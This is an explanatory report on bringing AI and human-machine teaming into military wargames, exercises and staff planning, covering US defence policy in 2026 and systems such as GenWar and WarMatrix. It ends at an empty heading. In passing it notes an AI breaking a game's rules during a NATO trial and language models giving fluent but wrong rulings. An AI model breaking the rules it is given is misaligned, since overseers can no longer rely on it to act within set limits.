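# Human-machine teaming and machine learning in military exercises, wargames and tabletop planning

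## What are wargames, exercises and tabletop planning, and where does a machine fit in?

Human-machine teaming in military planning means dividing a task between people and software that can propose or act, with each able to correct the other. The tasks are those armed forces do before a fight: playing through a possible war on a map (wargames), rehearsing it with real units (exercises) and talking a plan over around a table (tabletop planning). People did this work by hand for most of its history, and the US Navy's games before the Second World War are still often cited as a success. Over the past several years, the US Army and private companies have tried generative AI, software that writes text on request, in planning events and command exercises, as Wilcox and Metcalf report in *AI Command and Staff* (2026).

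### Four activities that people confuse

A wargame is a structured contest in which people make decisions for opposing sides and face the consequences within the game, without moving real forces. US joint planning doctrine defines it in much the same way, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, adopted that definition for its 2023 review of wargaming at the US Department of Defense (DOD), *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts*. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* divides the idea into three parts: players who make decisions, friction that makes deciding hard, and consequences that the players must deal with. Friction can come from a thinking opponent, short supplies or bad information.

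Definitions of wargames did not always emphasize human players. An older Pentagon dictionary entry, which the Marine Corps Association's *What if…?* quotes, defined a wargame as a simulation "by whatever means" of an operation between opposing forces, so a computer playing against itself would have qualified. NATO Allied Command Transformation now classes an event in which an automated system makes the decisions as "computer or simulation-assisted analysis and not a wargame", however many battles the system runs. Many people use the word more loosely, so it is worth checking whether humans made any decisions in a given "AI wargame".

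In an exercise, real units or staffs rehearse military tasks in the field, at headquarters or on computers. Evaluators generally grade them on how well they follow their training, plans and procedures, whereas wargame players are free to try unusual approaches, even if they lose.

"Tabletop exercise" is the loosest of the terms. It usually means that participants talk through their response to a scenario, often without an active opponent or formal rules. GAO nevertheless classifies it as a structured wargame that troops use to work through scenarios and find gaps in what their forces can do. NATO's nearest equivalent is the "seminar" game, a facilitated discussion in which nobody formally rules on the outcome.

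A model represents a system in mathematics or other logic, and a computer simulation runs that model forward in time. Unlike a wargame, a simulation can run without people, but a wargame can use one to work out the results of its players' choices.

Adjudication means deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves. An expert can decide the outcome, dice and combat tables can determine it, a simulation can compute it, or players can debate the odds until they agree. Most games mix fixed rules with expert judgement. NATO Allied Command Transformation considers trust in the rulings more important than perfect realism, but it also warns that using a results table based on industrial-age warfare would destroy confidence in a game about a future digital war.

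### What the games are for

People run wargames to analyse a problem, to teach, and to try out new ideas. Appleget, Kline and Burks, writing for the maritime security website CIMSEC, divide games slightly differently, into analytic, educational and experiential. Educational and experiential games improve the players, for instance by teaching an officer how a new weapon works or having them face an unfamiliar enemy, and usually produce nothing else. Analytic games produce findings and recommendations for a sponsor, the official who asked for the game. NATO distinguishes learning games, in which people learn through the players' decisions, from analytic games, in which people learn from those decisions.

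When sponsors use a game to try out ideas, both they and the players may learn from it. For example, a sponsor may give the players a weapon that does not exist yet to see what they do with it.

All these games have limits that matter a good deal once software makes repetition easy. No two groups of people play alike, so nobody can reproduce a wargame the way a laboratory reproduces a measurement. NATO Allied Command Transformation also cautions against using a wargame alone to predict likely outcomes. A game can show that something might happen, and perhaps why, but other methods then have to test that finding. A wargame alone also cannot provide validation, which for a model means checking that it represents the real world well enough for a stated purpose.

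### How a staff tests a plan

Wargaming is also a routine step in planning an operation. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022) describes the seven steps of the US Army's military decision-making process. The staff first receives a mission and gathers what it needs, then analyses the mission, sorting facts from assumptions. Third, it develops several candidate plans, called courses of action (COAs), and screens out any that could not accomplish the mission within the time, space and resources available. Fourth, it wargames the remaining plans. The staff then compares them, the commander approves one, and the staff writes the orders.

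The wargame moves in short cycles. The staff states what its own side will do, then works out how the enemy would react and how its own side would respond. *Team Training for Collaborative Cross-Functional Problem-Solving in Wargaming Exercises* (Jensen, Teo and Townsend, 2023) describes this cycle of action, reaction and counteraction in command staffs from the battalion upwards. When a cycle exposes a weakness, the staff amends the plan and plays it again.

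The whole process takes days or weeks, according to Kase and colleagues, who also complain of rigid assumptions and few chances to practise variations of a scenario. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* attributes the low number of repetitions to manual refereeing and static maps. A staff short of time may test only one plan against one enemy response.

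### One turn, played by hand

Suppose a brigade staff is testing a plan to cross a river before dawn. The Blue cell, which plays the staff's own side, announces that two battalions will gather in a wood and take the northern bridge, while engineers hold a floating bridge in reserve. The Red cell, which plays the adversary, learns only that vehicles are collecting near a wood, because that is all Red's drones could have seen. Blue expects Red to rush troops to the bridge, but Red instead fires rockets at the road junction behind the wood.

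The White cell, the staff who run and referee the game, now has to rule. Its referee, a retired engineer, consults a table and puts the chance of closing the junction for four hours at 60 per cent. She rolls a ten-sided die, on which one to six means closed, and gets a four, so the junction closes.

For Blue's counteraction, the operations officer sends the column down a farm track. The logistics officer objects that loaded fuel trucks will sink in it, so the tanks will reach the far bank with no fuel trucks behind them. Nobody had raised this in two days of planning. The referee agrees and rules that one company gets across two hours after sunrise and has to stop there. A recorder writes down the moves, the ruling and the reasons for it. Blue changes the plan to send the fuel forward the evening before, and everyone replays the turn with a different Red move.

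### What makes software a teammate

A computer could be involved in every part of that turn, but most of the possible uses would not be teaming. A spreadsheet that adds up the brigade's fuel is ordinary software, because it only does the calculations someone sets up. A program that played both sides overnight and delivered a finished order would be full automation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the research by the US scientific academies, requires an AI team member to have its own role and responsibilities and to work interdependently with the others. In the river crossing, that might be a program that detected the fuel problem without being asked and proposed moving the trucks early. The logistics officer could overrule it because she knew the depot would not open until midnight.

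*Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, lists four elements of a human-machine team: the humans, the machines, their interactions, and the interfaces through which they interact. The machine has "a degree of agency to make determinations", which distinguishes it from a spreadsheet. Planning tools are software with no physical form, and Nurkin and Siegel argue that the term "human-machine teaming" should cover such software as well as the example military people often picture, a pilot directing a few drones.

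Human-machine teaming works only if the person and the machine can correct each other. The National Academies cite NASA work that recommends two-way communication about goals and reasons, and transparency about what the automation is doing. An officer who cannot see why the program recommends moving the trucks can only accept or refuse. Researchers call the aim appropriate reliance, which means accepting a machine's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. One failure is automation bias, in which a person accepts the advice, or overlooks what it leaves out, when the available evidence should have prompted doubt. If an officer approves every recommendation, the system is in practice automatic.

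### The kinds of machine learning

Machine learning covers programs whose behaviour comes from data or practice instead of rules that a programmer wrote out. Three kinds matter for games.

Some models learn a game by playing it a very large number of times, trying moves and shifting towards those that score better. Programs trained partly or wholly in this way have beaten the best human players at Go and a leading conventional program at chess. The method needs a simulator, a defined set of moves and a score, none of which exists ready-made for a war. Kase and colleagues add that chess and Go players see the whole board, while a commander's information is incomplete and sometimes planted by the enemy. That makes it hard for a program to estimate a move's risks and gains, or what the other side thinks it stands to gain.

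Language models train on large amounts of text and answer written requests, so they can respond to a move that no designer foresaw. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) makes this its central point, arguing that earlier efforts at automation had largely ignored games in which players may attempt anything, and that language models opened those games to software. If Blue decides to bribe the mayor of the town by the bridge, a program trained on a fixed list of moves has no entry for it, but a language model can still write a response. That response may be fluent even when the judgement in it is poor.

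An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps. Software gives the model a situation, a goal and tools such as a map search or a fuel calculator. The model outputs an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats. Such an agent can play Red through a whole campaign, whereas a language model alone would answer a single question.

### Five jobs for a machine

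*Large Language Models and Games* (2024), a survey of entertainment games, lists roles a language model can take, including player, assistant, game master, designer and analyst of game records. In a military game, the machine's work falls into five jobs.

| Job | In the river crossing, by hand | With a machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building the scenario | White cell prepares the map, the forces and any planned surprises | A language model drafts them and White cell edits |
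| Drafting plans | Blue's staff writes its courses of action | Software proposes several, and the staff chooses and amends |
| Playing a side | Red's officers pick the rocket strike | An agent chooses Red's moves, or both sides' |
| Refereeing | The engineer reads her table and rolls the die | A simulation computes the result, or a language model writes the ruling |
| Recording and summarising | A recorder takes notes and someone later writes the report | Software captures the discussion and drafts the report |

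All five have real examples. James Moorhouse, a wargaming practitioner in Australia, writes in *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (Turn Zero, 2026) that language models and agents can draft a scenario, play a decent but imperfect Red cell, record the players, help with adjudication and write a first draft of the report. He says most of this was still at the demonstration stage about a year earlier. This is one practitioner's experience, and he warns that models produce rulings "that sound right and aren't". Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that helps draft plans by generating several courses of action for a staff to consider.

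The same program may do more than one of these jobs, and evidence that it does one well does not show that it does another well. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) classifies each system by the immediate use of its output, which is a sensible approach. An agent that picks Red's moves to give Blue an opponent is a sparring partner. If an analyst treats the same moves as a forecast of what a real adversary would do, the agent becomes a model of that adversary and needs much stronger evidence to support it.

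### The result or the thinking

If software had drafted the crossing plan in the earlier example, with the fuel trucks already forward, the plan would have been at least as good and the staff would have had it two days sooner. But the logistics officer and the operations officer would not have had their argument, and neither would know in the same way why the fuel had to move first.

Whether that counts as a loss depends on what makes a game valuable. It may be the result, such as a finding for a sponsor or a better plan, or it may be the thinking that the game forces players to do. Armstrong and Jones answer the question in their title, *Do You Have To Do "Analysis" To Call It A Wargame?*, with "Actually, No", because they consider practice in making decisions reason enough to play. Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* goes further and claims that players remember pivotal decisions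 for the rest of their lives because competition engages their emotions. This is a teacher's belief rather than a measured result, but many people who run games share it.

The planning wargame falls between the two. Appleget, Kline and Burks class it as analytic because it examines courses of action, and on that view a machine that examines them faster is a clear gain. But the people around the table will also have to carry out the plan. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a guide to division planning for large-scale combat, quotes the standard that a good plan helps people act effectively when something unforeseen happens, even if events do not follow the plan. Some of that help comes from the written plan, which software can clearly supply, and some comes from the understanding the staff gained by arguing the plan through. Wilcox and Metcalf describe the true effect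 of these tools on human thinking and decision-making as unexplored.

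## Who is calling for the integration, and what have they ordered?

The most forceful order came from Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, on 9 January 2026. He told the armed forces to build AI into their planning and experiments, and warned that budget officials would review exercises that made no meaningful use of it. (The Department of Defense took the name Department of War in September 2025.) The Air Force, Congress and companies that sell planning software are also pressing for more AI, though they want somewhat different things from it.

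### From too few good games to an agent for every entity

In 2015 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in a memo that the US military's ability to run wargames had "atrophied", and a push for more and better games began under him, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI*. By 2018 the Marine Corps was looking for an AI aid to planning. Games were also moving from boards and notecards onto computers. The Air Force's wargaming institute uses half a dozen simulation programs, and in 2025 the service let its members play Command, a popular strategy game, on secure networks.

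The Air Force then asked for a much bigger system. On 23 November 2025 its Futures and Concepts directorate published a request for information, which asks companies what they could supply without committing anyone to buy it. The directorate wanted a "fully digitized and scientific approach" to replace what it called analogue methods. AI agents would represent "every entity" in a game and respond to events on their own, and the system would be able to hold tens of thousands of entities. Taken literally, this means the river crossing described earlier would have an agent for each battalion and rocket battery, and perhaps each fuel truck.

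The directorate also wanted AI to develop courses of action for the players to choose from, turn the chosen one into tasking orders, work out second-order effects and give commanders an analysis during and after the game.

Speed was central to the request, in which the Air Force asked for as many as 10,000 simulations for every decision or input. In this approach, called a Monte Carlo method, analysts run the same situation many times with different chance events, so they can see the spread of outcomes and avoid mistaking a freak result for a typical one.

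The request called for agents that could play against each other, play against people, or join a human team. Only the last is human-machine teaming, and the first is not a wargame by NATO's definition. Because the request described all three as wargaming, it is hard to tell how much of the play the Air Force expects people to do in the future system. The request did say that the technology could let "every Airman" take part, so the directorate was not simply trying to remove human players.

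Companies had until 9 January 2026 to reply. Hegseth signed his memo the same day.

### What the January memo orders

In the memo that sets out its artificial intelligence strategy, the Department of War (2026) tells every part of the department to become "AI-first". Hegseth presents military AI as a race that the United States leads and could lose. He asks staffs to imagine how they would have designed their procedures and tactics if today's AI had existed, and then to rebuild them that way instead of only adding new tools to old procedures. For a planning staff, that would open the seven-step process itself to revision.

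Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are meant to show the rest of the department how quickly the integration can happen. Each has a single leader who must demonstrate progress every month. Two directly concern planning and games.

Ender's Foundry is the simulation project. Hegseth describes it in one line as faster development of AI-enabled simulation, with feedback loops that connect simulation to the development of new capabilities and to operations. The purpose is to stay ahead of enemies who also use AI.

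Agent Network covers AI agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Campaign planning takes a staff weeks and executing a kill chain takes a crew minutes, so an agent that is good at one may be no use for the other.

A third project, GenAI.mil, may change exercises more than either of the others because it reaches so many people. It gives the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial models. The Department of War's 12 January public announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, names Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. A captain on a brigade staff can ask one of these models for a draft course of action without waiting for anyone to build a planning system.

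The memo's instructions on planning and exercises are under the heading "AI-Native Warfighting". Hegseth wants AI and autonomy "more fully" incorporated into military planning, tactics development and experimentation. The table lists the orders most relevant to exercises and planning, with deadlines calculated from the memo's date. A combatant commander, in the second column, runs US operations in a region such as the Pacific or a field such as special operations.

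| Order | Who has to act | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appoint an AI integration lead | Each service chief and combatant commander | 8 February 2026 |
| Pick at least three projects to follow the first seven | Each military department, combatant command and defence agency | 8 February 2026 |
| Give a first demonstration with real users | Leaders of the seven projects | 9 July 2026 |
| Set criteria for "robust experimentation" with AI | The department's central AI office | None given |
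| Monitor the services' AI concepts and report to Hegseth | A senior official chosen by the Joint Staff | Every quarter |
| Review exercises and experiments that lack meaningful AI | The Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation | None given |

The integration leads have the broadest job. They are responsible for the "co-evolution" of AI tools with the ways of fighting that use them, and for the experiments that test both. It is sensible to give this to one person, because a tool that drafts plans in minutes is of little use to a staff that still allows two days for drafting, and once the staff changes its timetable, it will want different things from the tool.

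### The threat to exercise budgets

The last order in the table has the most force because it concerns funding. Exercises and experiments that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities" are referred to the Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, whose office analyses the department's spending, for "resourcing adjustment".

That wording is loose. An adjustment could be a cut or extra money to buy the missing software. Hegseth did not define "meaningfully", and the experimentation criteria would be the natural place to do it. He mentioned exercises and experiments but not wargames or tabletop exercises. A large headquarters exercise in which a staff wargames its plan is presumably covered, but a seminar game at a war college may not be.

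An officer who organises an exercise now has a reason to include AI whether or not it serves the exercise's purpose. There are good reasons to leave it out of some exercises. For example, an exercise that tests whether a division headquarters can still plan after jamming has cut its network should not include a planning assistant that runs in a distant data centre. Hegseth made no exception for that case. A defender of the order would answer that large organisations put off new tools indefinitely unless somebody penalises the delay, and that a review still lets the organiser explain. The order's effect depends largely on how the reviewing office uses its discretion.

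Other parts of the memo add to the pressure. Hegseth told the AI office to measure how quickly the seven projects deploy their tools and how much time they save, and to develop measures of "usage and mission impact" for the wider effort. Future funding is to depend mainly on the usage and impact measures. Usage is easy to count, but a tool that officers open every day and trust too much would score well on it. Mission impact could in principle include the quality of a staff's plans, but someone would have to work out how to score that. The memo contains no instruction to measure what happens to planners' own judgement.

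### "Imperfect alignment"

Hegseth justified the pace by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word to mean that a system pursues what its designers and users intend. If he meant this, he was accepting that some of the department's tools will behave in ways nobody wanted. But the sentence appears in a passage about learning speed and adoption rates, so he may have meant agreement among the department's offices. The first reading is more natural in a strategy about AI, though the text is ambiguous.

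He offered no evidence for the comparison, and the result is probably different for a game than for combat. A faulty tool does less harm in a rehearsal. If a planning agent sends the fuel trucks down a muddy track in a wargame and the logistics officer objects, the staff has lost an afternoon and learned something about the agent. That is an argument for using AI in games early, but it depends on someone objecting. Otherwise the error goes into a plan that people may one day carry out.

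The memo makes such errors harder to catch in at least one way. Hegseth listed testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to learn how one model behaves before the next arrives.

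### What the department has done since

On 14 May 2026, Cameron Stanley, the head of the AI office, told a House subcommittee that the office had launched seven Pace-Setting Projects (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He described Ender's Foundry as an advanced simulation environment for "optimizing human-machine teaming" and developing new tactics. It uses data from live exercises, and the office runs it with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the department's agency for high-risk research. The January memo had not spelled out human-machine teaming as a purpose of the project and does not use the phrase. Stanley reported no results from the project.

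Stanley was much more confident about AI in actual operations. "The question now is not whether it works," he wrote, but how to extend it to three million people. His main evidence was Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, in which two of the office's data and command systems had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets. He said they had cut targeting timelines from days to seconds. Those figures do not show how well the officers involved evaluated the software's output, and finding targets during a war is a different task from testing a plan beforehand.

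His figures for GenAI.mil are more relevant to planning staffs. The platform had over 1.2 million users and 60,000 AI agents, and the department had trained more than 30,000 people. There was about one trained person for every forty users, so most users had presumably learned by trying things out.

Agent Network followed in June. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* lists as partners the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, and the software companies Palantir and Lumbra. Agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to a commander within seconds. The announcement stresses that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. It is mostly about targeting and battle management, and barely mentions campaign planning, which was half of the project's scope in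 January.

The services have been choosing their follow-on projects. *WarMatrix*, a U.S. Air Force slide briefing from August 2026, presents the service's new wargaming system as one of these. Air Combat Command describes the system as human-machine teaming that keeps human judgement "central to planning and adjudication".

There is much less public evidence of action on the orders aimed most directly at exercises. Stanley's statement does not mention the experimentation criteria, the integration leads or the funding review. The department does not appear to have published any criteria by early December 2026, and no public case has emerged of an exercise losing money for lack of AI. The leads may well be in place, since the department was not required to announce them. The WarMatrix slides list a decision by the spending office on a "Next-Gen Wargame" as still to be determined, which is a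 small sign that the office is involved.

In November 2026 the department renamed the AI office the Super Intelligence Office, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported that the office's mission and programmes continue as before.

### Niewood on playing the enemy

A year after the Air Force's request, Eliahu Niewood, one of the officials who will have to make it work, was more cautious. Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's Studies and Analysis division and its Integrated Capabilities Office, spoke on 30 November 2026 at the Mitchell Institute, a think tank belonging to the Air & Space Forces Association. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reported his remarks.

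Niewood said that the tools the Air Force is using to explore concepts and courses of action for Blue "apply equally well" to Red, and that the service definitely plans to use them for both. But he said it does not really know how to put the fog of war (the confusion and missing information that commanders face) into a game, even for its own side. AI could "maybe" help, he said, if designers could build personas of commanders and operators.

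David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general and the institute's dean, suggested that such simulation would be especially useful for modeling China, which has not recently fought a major regional war that Americans could watch. Niewood agreed, and added that adversaries may think differently, and may use and limit technology in different ways. The Air Force is working with the intelligence agencies to understand how enemies might use AI.

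These remarks are in tension. If the enemy thinks differently, a tool developed on American concepts will not automatically play Red as well as it plays Blue. Someone has to build in the enemy's way of thinking, and the lack of recent Chinese wars, which makes a simulated Chinese commander attractive, also leaves little to check one against. Niewood saw part of the problem, since he listed "What do we think they're doing?" among the questions still to be answered. The 2025 request for agents playing "every entity" had included no such caveat, at least as Air & Space Forces Magazine described it.

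### Congress and its auditors

Congress has also pushed for military AI, in more general terms. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate committees both wrote AI provisions into their versions of the fiscal year 2026 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets policy for the armed forces. They directed the secretary to bring in commercial AI, develop frameworks for governing it and set up teams from across the department to manage, oversee and assess models.

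The provisions cover AI across the department, but they could still matter for wargames. Hegseth's board can waive only requirements that are not in law, so it could waive the department's own testing rules but not a duty to assess models that Congress has written into statute.

GAO auditors have looked at the people needed for this work. Their 2023 review of wargaming covered basics such as common education and qualifications for those who design and run games. In October 2026 they examined the office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022. Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, the month after Hegseth told the department to speed up.

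### Allies and China

America's allies have adopted military AI without a directive as blunt as the January memo. The UK's 2022 Defence AI Strategy aimed to make British defence an "AI ready" organisation. In 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven, the American command and targeting software, for its operational headquarters.

Some allies will also encounter the new American tools directly. Hegseth wrote that the department would draw on its partners' capabilities and investments, and the WarMatrix slides list the Royal Australian Air Force in the system's "community of interest" and include usage rights for coalition members. An ally that plans alongside the Americans may use their software before it has its own policy on AI in wargames.

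China appears in most American arguments for moving quickly, usually as the competitor in a race. Stanley told Congress that, by experts' estimates, the Chinese state had put $150 billion to $300 billion into energy and computing infrastructure for AI in recent decades. He did not name the experts, and spending on power stations and data centres is weak evidence of how a Chinese headquarters plans a campaign.

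Chinese policy documents are better evidence of what the Chinese government wants. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI development plan that called for AI to support command decisions and military simulation, among other defence uses. That was more than eight years before Hegseth's memo. The plan states intent, but it cannot show whether Chinese staffs now plan better, or even differently, because of AI.

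### Who gains from the orders

The people giving the orders are mostly civilian officials: Hegseth, Stanley and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who said when the strategy came out that "speed defines victory in the AI era". They want adoption across the whole force and have staked their reputations on its pace. Niewood, also an official, has the narrower aim of a better wargame. Deptula is both a retired general and a think-tank dean, and his institute's parent association exists to support the Air Force. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, which approves of the strategy's ambition, is part of the department's own National Defense University. Few of these people and institutions are very independent of the programmes, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

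The companies have the most obvious interest. Besides Palantir and Lumbra, the WarMatrix slides list OpenAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the mapping company Esri and the software firm Code Metal in the same community of interest as the military users, though a listed company does not necessarily have a contract. Hegseth's memo makes fast delivery of new models a main criterion in purchasing. It also requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", so a company that wants to forbid some lawful military uses of its model will struggle to win them.

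Scale AI, which sells AI agents for military planning, has gone furthest in telling the department what to do next. Its advertisement on the news site Defense One, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, offers planning staffs a guide to deploying such agents. It cites results from Thunderforge, a project of the department's Defense Innovation Unit with the Pacific and European commands. The advertisement does not give a baseline for the 36 per cent figure, which is best treated as a sales claim.

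Scale AI has nevertheless made one of the more useful proposals. In a paper on wargaming and experimentation, it urges the deputy secretary to require a comparison in every major wargame that uses AI. Some staffs would plan with AI agents and others without, and the organisers would record how each performed. Scale AI wants the comparison as part of an "engine for force-wide adoption" and says its purpose is to understand the benefits that AI delivers, so it assumes that there are benefits. A fair trial would also have to record the bad advice that staffs accepted and the problems they overlooked, and someone other than the seller should do the scoring. The comparison would then produce evidence about planners as well as software, which the January memo does not ask anyone to collect.

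## What is the integration meant to achieve, and do more runs deliver it?

Thomas Lawhead, a senior Air Force strategy official, complained in January 2026 that preparing a wargame takes his service six months to a year. Playing it can take weeks, and after each move "a bunch of dudes and dudettes sitting around a table" decide who won. All this produces one carefully prepared result, which Lawhead called a "Monte Carlo" of one (Heckmann, *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming*, 2026).

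Much of the case for AI in wargames starts from the complaint that a single game can take a year and could easily have gone the other way. The argument is that quicker games, run thousands of times, should teach more. Whether they do depends on what someone wants to learn, and the people building these systems have several different aims.

### Seven aims

Some of the aims concern a game's result and others its players.

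| Aim | What its supporters hope for | Result or players? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster preparation | A game ready in days or weeks | Result |
| More options explored | Dozens of plans examined instead of two or three | Result |
| More repetitions | The same situation again, with other choices or other luck | Result if software plays, players if people do |
| A more realistic adversary | A Red that fights like a particular enemy | Both |
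| Better records | A log of each decision, each ruling and the reasons | Mostly result |
| Staff practised in using AI | Officers who know what the tools are good for | Players |
| A test bed for the AI | Evidence of how a tool behaves before anyone relies on it in war | Neither: it concerns the software |

Proposals usually aim for both speed and breadth. *Generative Wargaming*, an outline from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), promises games that can be built and run in days instead of months, and analysis of dozens of alternative futures. People without technical training could use the simulations by typing questions.

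Repetition is the aim most likely to cause confusion, because the word can mean people playing more games or software running more of them. The US Army War College wants an AI-assisted game to give its students more practice at building campaigns, according to its journal War Room (2026), and Small Wars Journal describes a similar hope at the Command and General Staff College. An officer who commands in ten games has ten chances to make mistakes and find out why. If software plays ten thousand games overnight, an analyst gets a table of outcomes, but the officer gets no practice.

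A realistic enemy could serve either purpose. In the Mindgame tournament, Marines and other troops play against an AI-controlled adversary and get a language-model tool for reviewing their play (Harper, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, 2026).

The last two aims need games in which things go wrong. Kelly Diaz, who manages APL's wargaming programme, said in AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies* that treating software as a partner is new to most people who drive a ship or crew a gun. She wants them to learn where a language model "might not be a great application". NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway ran a wargame on 28 November 2025 to find out whether human-AI teaming was viable in wargaming at all. Its *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases: AI playing alone, people playing with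 AI help, and a second cooperative game with the rules in a more structured format. A game in which the AI broke the rules was useful for that purpose, though it would not have helped a commander who needed a plan.

### GenWar: plain speech into a physics engine

Johns Hopkins APL announced its GenWar (generative wargaming) Lab in October 2025 and described two main tools (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025). GenWar TTX is for tabletop exercises, with AI agents acting as advisers and enemy leaders. GenWar Sim connects commercial language models to the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM). AFSIM is a government-owned simulation program that calculates what happens when forces meet.

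Kevin Mather, who heads the lab, described to Army Times how GenWar Sim handles an order. A player says or types something like "I'd like to attack here", and the language model turns that into database entries. Code that APL added to AFSIM reads the entries and carries out the commands, and AFSIM computes the outcome from its physics-based models. The language model then puts the outcome into ordinary language. Players who dislike the outcome, or whose expert adviser calls their move unrealistic, can go back one turn and try again. The system logs all of it.

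In this design the language model does not decide whether a missile hits, which removes the risk of a fluent but unfounded ruling on that question. But if the model misreads an order, AFSIM will simulate the wrong one. AFSIM also depends on data and assumptions about each unit. In the river crossing described earlier, a physics engine could calculate whether Red's rockets reach the road junction, but a person or another system has to decide whether Red would fire at the junction or the bridge.

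GenWar Sim returns results in about a minute, whereas a conventional simulation study takes months. Diaz told AFCEA's magazine that a study lasting three to twelve months goes into far more detail, and that GenWar Sim is meant to help people have better-informed discussions. Mather spoke of "70% to 80% solutions that are not the answer". He did not say what the percentages were measured against, so they are best read as a figure of speech.

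Diaz also expects the tool to settle some disagreements, because people with decades of experience can feed the problem into GenWar Sim instead of arguing over it. That is useful if they disagree about the range of a radar, but the benefit is less clear if the disagreement is like the one over the fuel trucks.

The bigger ambition belongs to GenWar TTX. Edward White, its lead at APL, wants to run "potentially hundreds of wargames in a matter of days" and look for patterns in the results. Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, supports using AI in games but told Army Times that he worries about strategic analysis shrinking to "Here is what an LLM said". (An LLM is a large language model.)

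### WarMatrix at GE 26

The Air Force first used WarMatrix in a real event at the GE 26 Benchmark Wargame, which ran for two weeks at the offices of the contractor Systems Planning and Analysis in Alexandria, Virginia, and ended on 27 March 2026. The more than 150 participants included leaders of Pacific Air Forces, staff from the Air Force Warfare Center, planners from other services and allied countries, senior officials playing roles, and technical experts (U.S. Air Force, *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*, 2026).

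The players completed "more than six" moves, each covering 24 hours of the imagined war. Simulations informed the referees' rulings. The Air Force credits WarMatrix with faster scenario development, repeatable rulings, and a record that ties decisions to evidence. It says the game gave its leaders insights into future concepts and forces, and produced a large dataset for later analysis.

That covers roughly a week of war in two weeks of play. The Air Force did not report how many times the software ran each move, or how its rulings compared with those experts would have made by hand. Judging by the published evidence, GE 26 had better records but was still close to Lawhead's "Monte Carlo" of one.

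The clearest claim about speed came later, in August 2026 slides from the U.S. Air Force. They reported that more than 150 users, presumably the GE 26 participants, had "demonstrated" a 70 to 80 per cent cut in the time needed to develop wargames and war plans. According to the slides, a game previously took 12 to 18 months, while Lawhead had said six months to a year. A 75 per cent cut would therefore leave between six weeks and four and a half months, depending on the starting point. The Air Force has not published the measurement, and one event with no comparison group could not establish such a saving, although a database of 22,000 platforms plausibly reduces manual data entry.

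It is also unclear how much of the adjudication people will still do. Lawhead said the system would adjudicate "instead of humans doing it". Two months later the service said human judgement stayed central to adjudication. The August slides advertise "100% Engagement Adjudication" with outcomes from AFSIM, and list AI-generated courses of action among the work still under way. Most of these statements would be consistent if AFSIM computes individual fights while people rule on the campaign. That may be the arrangement, but the Air Force has not said so explicitly.

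Even the speed target is uncertain. Air & Space Forces Magazine understood the US Air Force's 2025 request as up to 10,000 simulations per decision, while C4ISRNET's *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (2026) reports that the service wanted simulations 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, one simulated day takes about nine seconds, and 10,000 such runs in sequence on one machine take a whole day. A game that pauses overnight between moves would need more than one machine to finish them in time.

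Global 21 was the largest and most sophisticated wargame in the Naval War College's history, with more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. The college added simulation to the refereeing and language models to the analysis, and both needed more computers, specialists and floor space. Staff had to run models, check their outputs and resolve odd results between moves, which left less time for players' decisions. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (November 2026), the organisers Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk warn that designers may start fitting the length of a turn to the time a model takes to run.

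Their experience also qualifies the hope for better records. One of the AI tools was MAGE, which the Air Force's slides show as a component of WarMatrix. It searched the game's data for key findings while analysts did the same separately. The organisers report that such tools can struggle to distinguish important events from the rest of a complicated battle. People still have to identify the few decisions that mattered, even if software stores them all.

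### What ten thousand runs cannot fix

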